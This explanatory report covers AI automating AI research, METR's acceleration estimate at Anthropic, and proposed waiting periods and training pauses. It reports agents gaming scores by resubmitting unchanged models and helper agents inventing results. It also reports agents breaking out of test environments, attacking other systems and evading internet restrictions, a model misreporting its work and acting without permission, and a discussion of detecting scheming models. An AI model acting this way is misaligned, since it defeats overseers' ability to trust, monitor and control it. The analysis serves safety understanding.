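The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. The evaluator combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average.

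Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Adding "well-characterized" was a fair correction, because the method requires a failure that people already know how to measure.

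The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They paid people $150 an hour and allowed each person up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for that long would have cost roughly $130, excluding GPUs.

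Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If all the ideas were equally good on average and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the agents would typically lead by about 16 points without having better ideas. The best of 150 would be about 26 points above the average, and the best of four about 10 points above it.

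The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends on whether average or best results are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The experiment's clearest finding is that agents can try a great many ideas cheaply. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

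In another test, which came close to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison gives Sonnet 5 an advantage, because it optimised for the same simulated conversations that produced the score, while Anthropic's ordinary training has to cover much more than ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

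In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. They closed 97% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Agents can find methods that work on the models and data they used but fail on others.

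### Two papers that the experts rejected

Those agents always had a score to improve, but many research questions don't have one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is working from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

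The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors then scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

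The agent working on tables considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, after small tests that mostly used artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". A few failed attempts don't show that something is impossible, especially when the tests may be too small to detect a success.

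The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some encouraging results, so the agent dropped the other two after five hours. The paper's reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent had apparently picked its five main personality traits by hand and had given little justification for its training data. He also found the paper so full of qualifications that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

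Before the agents finished, AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. But these reviews listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool. Both agents stopped with over half of their model budget unspent.

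A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better on the question about tables. It found suitable real-world data, but used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for larger experiments or writing.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had made no progress. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the complaints are specific and AI reviewers made many of them too. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

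The study didn't include a team of people and agents, which would have tested co-improvement directly. An experienced colleague might have needed only a few minutes to tell the persona agent not to drop the other two methods. If that advice had rescued the project, Weston and Foerster would have good evidence that collaboration is faster for this kind of research.

### An intern who needs help

OpenAI's researchers already work in something like teams of people and AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research jobs when people direct it, even jobs that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

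Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, since people also step in when they change their minds. OpenAI also doesn't report how long the interventions took, which affects how much time the agents saved. A researcher who spends five minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task keeps nearly all the time saved, but one who has to follow the work closely to know when to step in keeps much less.

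The figures may also omit the tasks where human judgement matters most. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success may be harder to classify when the task is to choose between two promising research directions than when it is to repair a program.

OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was at the same time calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also hopes an automated researcher could work on safety, so that safeguards advance along with capabilities.

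### Why safety may be harder to hand over

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that AI will speed up capability and alignment research equally. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm once people rely on it, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. They have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and judge what the results show about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

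According to Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, people are systematically bad at some of these judgements. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers tend to miss. This can happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

Combining the evidence is also difficult, because the overall conclusion can be far too confident even when each test result is correct. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. A safe model passes every test, while a scheming one passes any given test 20% of the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption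 that lets a scheming model pass every one, the chance that it is scheming is about one in 21.

Agents could make such mistakes more common, because copies of one model share training and therefore many blind spots. Agents also produce more research than people can check carefully, and they make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

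In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, for example, helped to discredit the idea that light travels through an "aether". Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake if they discover it only after a dangerous model is in use. This argument applies mainly to future systems. Misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, so developers can still learn from many of their mistakes.

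The essay *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic. It suggests letting models try many ideas, including poor ones, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. Even if research judgement proves hard to automate, automating the engineering would let researchers get much more done. The case for repeating experiments is convincing for errors due to chance, which repetition can expose. But if a model repeats a test that rests on a false assumption, it will probably get the same wrong answer again. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve how alignment work is evaluated. That addresses the right problem, though people would still need a way to tell whether the new evaluations were better.

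Even with good measurements, alignment research could fall behind capabilities research. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, whereas some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent that needs one hour per attempt can make 48 attempts in the time another takes to make a single two-day attempt. If capabilities remain quick to measure, automating both kinds of research would widen the gap between them.

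### What people still do

People's suggestions for methods seem to matter less than they used to. Chen and colleagues compared 30 agent runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. In a further experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), they gave each of five agents a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, but the effect disappeared after about 20 methods.

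In Anthropic's earlier study, by contrast, giving agents different starting points helped a lot, even when the starting points were vague. The agents in the later study used a newer model and shared a literature survey, either of which may have made the hints unnecessary. The later result is evidence against Weston and Foerster's claim about speed, at least for problems with a clear score. But the later study tested a single proposal at the start, not continuing collaboration, and all the agents had read research written by people.

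Everyday technical help is shrinking too. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

People still chose the questions in all these studies, but mostly because the designers had reserved that job for them. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures, and Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from existing papers. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, and reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is a weak measure, since an important decision may take only one sentence. None of this evidence shows how well agents would choose questions if developers let them.

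AI now helps detect wrong results. In the study of the ten failures, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that a different model would recognise. The agents also weren't trying hard to hide their cheating. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results.

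Judging what a result is worth has proved harder to automate. Both reviewers in that study thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents also reported their failures honestly, but they misjudged which ideas deserved a better test and when to start again. AI reviewers were right to reject both papers, so they might eventually take over some of this judgement. But neither paper was good, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

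## Anthropic in 2026: how much faster AI research became, and what people still decide

The experiments on automated researchers tested AI on single problems, while METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up a whole company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result.

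According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's estimate and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), and records of headcount and of spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

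### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so harder tests can be used to measure progress once models solve nearly all of the easier ones. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. For example, if scores used to rise 14 points a year, they would have risen about 27 points in the past year.

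| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |

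The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give a wider range, and the figure for all developers is lower than the whole interval. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own scores are probably the better guide.

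The 1.9 figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because METR included newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these as Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October and were still unreleased.

The unreleased models matter a great deal to the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump from Claude Mythos, with the trend otherwise unchanged. In the 14-point example, a single jump of 6 points would make one year look 1.4 times as fast as usual, but the next year would be ordinary again. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more likely, but outsiders can't test them, and three models are few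 to base a trend on.

The index has other weaknesses. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a press report by Chan and Huamani, mentions METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that are easy to grade and may not extend to "messy" ones. This is a large exception, and the AI agents whose two papers the experts rejected had failed at messy work of this kind. According to Infobae, METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

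### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR saw the figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Models trained with more compute usually perform better, but compute had been growing for years, so it could explain a faster trend only if its own growth had sped up. For example, if compute used to quadruple every year and each quadrupling added the same number of points to the index, compute would have to grow sixteenfold every year to double the yearly gain.

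Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR is very uncertain about this figure. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted.

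The argument from duration is inconclusive. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, and that reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, seemed to be responsible. These models' scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as other models' scores. One new training method can therefore speed up progress for a long time, whoever invented it. To rule out this explanation at Anthropic, METR would need to know what drove each recent improvement.

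METR did see evidence of that kind, but readers can't see it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and which findings depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

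Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. Two safety measures do conflict here, because outside scrutiny requires the same details that might speed up competitors. But the redactions also suited a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could have avoided most of the conflict by giving a fuller account in confidence to a regulator or a second group of assessors.

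### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because one person's productivity differs from that of the company as a whole.

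Making part of the work much faster can speed up the whole far less. Suppose that AI makes 55% of the work needed for a new model 12 times as fast, and that the other 45% takes as long as before because it consists of waiting for experiments to run or agreeing on what to try next. The whole then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original time, which is a twofold speedup. If AI did its share instantly, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.2 times, limited by the remaining human and machine time.

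People also tend to report how much faster they work, but faster work isn't always more valuable. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools earlier in the year, the median reported speedup was threefold, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's author considers this very unlikely. By the same reasoning, a twelvefold gain is even harder to believe, although the models have improved since then.

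Code output is easier to count but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from the eightfold increase that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

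More code also means less human attention per line. An engineer who merges eight times as much code in the same working hours can spend at most an eighth as long on each line. Claude has taken over some of the checking. According to BestHub's *AI Is Accelerating AI*, an automated reviewer at Anthropic now catches about a third of the bugs that would otherwise have reached the company's working software. This helps, but the rest of those bugs still get through.

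### What people still decide

People direct most of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing on its own. METR saw signs, though, that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

By Anthropic's own measure, automation looks more advanced. In September, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure is compatible with METR's finding because it measures Claude's share of the work, not its share of the important decisions. For example, Claude might lead a week-long project to clean up training data, while a few people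 decide in an hour which training method the next model will use.

Claude may already be able to help with such decisions. BestHub describes a test at Anthropic that compared Claude's choices with researchers' own in 129 cases. The best Claude model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the first is indistinguishable from a tie. The second is a clear lead for Claude, provided that the graders could tell which choice was better. This is hard to establish because researchers usually don't try the option they reject.

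Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research direction for the year. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the judgement needed to choose a direction. Anthropic thinks progress could speed up without that judgement, because most research between major breakthroughs is incremental and Claude already does such work well. People would then do only a small percentage of the work, but they would still choose what to pursue.

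In this arrangement, people would guide the loop without slowing it much, as long as a decision takes minutes and the work that follows takes days. To guide it, they must also understand what they are deciding. If Claude proposes the experiments, runs them and summarises the results, a researcher who chooses between two summaries has little more influence than AllPath's operator had.

### When a warning threshold counts as crossed

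Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez describes it as the point when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The threshold is an early warning and doesn't mean a catastrophe is likely.

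Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The company was less confident of this than before. One reason, Benzinga (2026) reports, was that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models did so well on them that further improvement no longer showed.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version of its report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

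METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also writes that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

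METR (2026) had already objected in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. The later findings illustrate this possibility, since Anthropic's research had sped up while people still did much of it.

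Part of the dispute is over whether the threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, counts the whole increase or only the part caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of 0.9 is 0.72). If only AI's part counts, Anthropic was still below the threshold in October, and total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to meet it, assuming AI's share stayed at 80%. Both the 1.9 and the 80% are so uncertain that the true value could easily be above or below 2.

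A threshold of 2 is a poor trigger for safety measures if the company waits until it is sure it has passed it. The lower end of METR's 95% interval is about four-fifths of its central estimate. If the interval kept those proportions, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval lay above 2. The company would probably have passed the threshold some time earlier, so it would have less time than planned to secure its models.

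In its November filings, Anthropic moved away from that kind of waiting. It first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then treated the threshold as met based on the progress it expected. This is a sensible way to use an early warning, because acting a few months too soon does little harm compared with discovering too late that the warning was justified. It also makes the decision depend on the company's own forecast, so outsiders need to be able to check the forecast as well as the measurements.

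### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress during the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. thezvi goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

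A doubled rate of progress doesn't mean the rate will keep rising, since Anthropic could have moved to a faster pace and stayed there. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models has to save more time than the growing difficulty of research adds.

A modest difference in how much each generation of AI helps with research can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If one generation takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes later research 50% faster but leaves problems that are 30% harder, the next takes 12 × 1.3 / 1.5 = 10.4 months and the one after that about nine. If each generation makes research only 20% faster, the next takes 13 months and the one after that about 14. Progress then slows down, even though AI is still making research faster than it would otherwise be.

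Nathan Lambert, who researches language models, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to AI development but friction uses up part of each gain. In the calculation about twelvefold productivity, for example, waiting and deciding absorbed most of the benefit. METR's results fit his view and the start of a runaway loop equally well. They show that the gains so far have been large, even after losses. Lambert would therefore have to explain why the losses should grow from here, while those who expect a runaway have to explain why they shouldn't, given that the easiest work is usually automated first.

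Money is another possible limit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but agents also need computing power to run. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as ordinary users have, which lets the companies do more with the same models. If some of the acceleration comes from running ever more agents, it will last only as long as the company can keep increasing its spending. Better models would then be only part of the cause, and they might not be enough to keep the loop going on their own.

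### Capabilities and safety at different speeds

METR's factor of 1.9 describes how fast capabilities improved. METR did not measure how fast Anthropic's ability to test, monitor and correct its models improved, so safety work may have kept up or fallen far behind. The same AI assistants could help with both capabilities and safety research, but they will probably help most with the research that is easiest to grade, which excludes much of the alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

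Some safety work also takes a fixed amount of time. Rodriguez points out that as the loop speeds up, there is less time to verify that each new model is safe before it helps build the next one. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about three months of one another. If a thorough test of Model 2 had taken three months, at least one successor would have been ready before the test ended, and Anthropic's researchers might have used Model 2 to develop it. Testing several models in parallel would help with the workload but wouldn't make any single test faster. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period guarantees some time for such checks, but far less than three months.

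Assessors would need a second set of measurements alongside the index to learn whether safety is keeping pace. They could record how long a new model is used internally before the main safety tests are complete, what share of its research actions a person or an independent monitor reviews, and how many serious faults are found only after the model has helped train a successor. If these figures held steady while capabilities improved twice as fast, the extra speed would have done little to reduce safety. Anthropic could supply most of them without revealing how its training works, so the reason it gave for its redactions would apply less.

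## Waiting periods and training pauses: what slowing down costs

Anthropic decided to slow down part of its research while AI was speeding that research up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a legal limit on how soon developers may use a new model to improve the next one. He also describes two steps that Anthropic took on its own, the 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run.

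His first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed three broader steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei still rejects a complete stop. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and doesn't want to give up the benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

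### The plan of 30 November

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles Amodei proposes for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, not only when they release it. A government agency or a licensed third party would test the models and audit the companies, and independent evaluators would work inside them. The authorities could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities. The remaining principle is the waiting period for new models that are much more capable than earlier ones.

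The training delay is a separate measure that affects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| Measure | What has to wait | How long | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed law | Using a much more capable new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides so | Research with older models |
| Anthropic's trial | The same, for models that advance the frontier | 14 days | Research with older models, and safety work with the new one |
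| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of the next model | November to January, or longer | Small-scale internal research |

A waiting period avoids having to ban the use of AI in AI research. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data to full RSI. He thinks AI isn't yet capable of full RSI but may be soon, and that no company should attempt it.

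### What the time is for

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If future models could each build a better successor in ten days, a chain of six successors would take 60 days. If every model had to wait 60 days before starting on the next, each step would take 70 days and the whole chain 420. Researchers would have two months to study each model before it influenced another. Developers could keep making improvements with older models in the meantime.

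Two weeks may be too short for some of this study. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to develop problems that are harder to detect quickly, such as those involving many agents, long tasks or memory, so her proposed waiting period starts at ten days and might rise to 90. The service agent that learned to give unjustified refunds is a small example, since it behaved well for dozens of rounds before its safety collapsed.

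The exemption for safety work gives that work an advantage. Suppose a new model makes all research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. During a 60-day wait, safety researchers who use the new model do as much as they would have done in 90 days with the old one, while capability researchers do only 60 days' worth. The advantage is smaller if AI helps less with safety research, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. Anthropic lets safety researchers use the new model only after judging it safe enough for internal use.

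The exemption also creates a loophole. Research on why a model behaves as it does can make it more capable as well as safer, so somebody has to decide which projects count as safety work, and at Anthropic the company itself decides. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases but doesn't say anyone will check which jobs used the new model during the 14 days.

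Anthropic is using the training delay to protect its model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. According to Mynavi News, it has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is reviewing its training data and the environments in which models practise tasks. It is also replacing outside software with its own where it can.

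These changes are substantial, but they don't show how much harder the weights have become to steal or whether the next model will be better aligned. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, so outsiders would learn more from a published standard for that decision than from the number of people reassigned.

### What a wait costs

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because research continues with the older model. Suppose that the new model would make research m times as fast. In a wait of w days, the older model helps researchers do work that would have taken w/m days with the new one. The delay is therefore

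w − w/m = w(1 − 1/m)

If m is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays each generation of models by 20 days, and a 14-day wait delays each by just under five. This illustrative table shows the total delay over six generations.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
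| 2 times as fast | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 5 times as fast | 67 days | 288 days | 432 days |

Waiting periods and training pauses slow progress only a little while each new model helps only a little more than the last, and they slow it more when new models make a big difference. This makes them useful as a speed limit, because they have the most effect when self-improvement is accelerating fastest.

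The delay is also shorter than the time available for study. With a 60-day wait and an m of 1.5, researchers get a total of 360 days to study six models, and the waits delay progress by 120 days, or one day for every three days of study. If m is 5, the same 360 days of study delay progress by 288 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached similar totals with a much more detailed model. They used the latest takeoff model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain the modest effect the same way, saying that developers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

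The agreement is partly a coincidence, since nobody knows the right m or the number of generations. In the simple formula, the 60-day wait delays progress about 4.3 times as much as the 14-day one, but in the simulation it delays progress only 3.4 times as much. One possible reason is that the formula assumes each new model becomes available for research before the next one is finished. If the next one is finished sooner, the waits overlap.

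For example, suppose that without a wait the first generation takes 60 days and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Six generations then take 164 days. If we calculate each model's dates in turn, a 14-day wait adds 27 days, almost the same as in the table, but a 60-day wait adds only 94 instead of 120. With the 60-day wait, several waits run at once, and the developer is using a model two or three generations old.

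All these estimates depend on AI research speeding up roughly as the forecasters expect. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks AI that can fully automate AI research probably won't arrive in 2027. If each new model helps with research less than the project assumes, the waits will sacrifice less and delay superintelligence less.

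The training delay, by contrast, postpones a whole new base model. Small-scale research continues and may produce better training methods, so Anthropic could recover some of the six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model earlier, from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. So far, it is harder to see a commercial cost from the latest delay. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

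### Pauses that incidents forced

OpenAI's pauses were less orderly. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

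In September, another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons. In tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

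OpenAI planned to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning, so not all the work on that model was lost. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi, in *AI #195*, reports that this model matched Anthropic's latest, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on another index. OpenAI remained competitive after two pauses and a cancelled release. It might have been further ahead without them, and it says the September pause set it back against competitors.

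Preventive waits can save time if they avoid such stops. At an m of 1.5, a 14-day wait loses 4.7 days per generation, so it would make up the lost time if it prevented one two-week stop every three generations. A 60-day wait loses 20 days per generation, which is longer than a two-week stop, so to be worthwhile it would have to prevent longer stops, or harm that matters for other reasons.

But a waiting period wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's incidents, which happened during training and testing. A waiting period begins only after training ends, and it still allows safety tests. To avoid such incidents, developers need strong safeguards before training starts.

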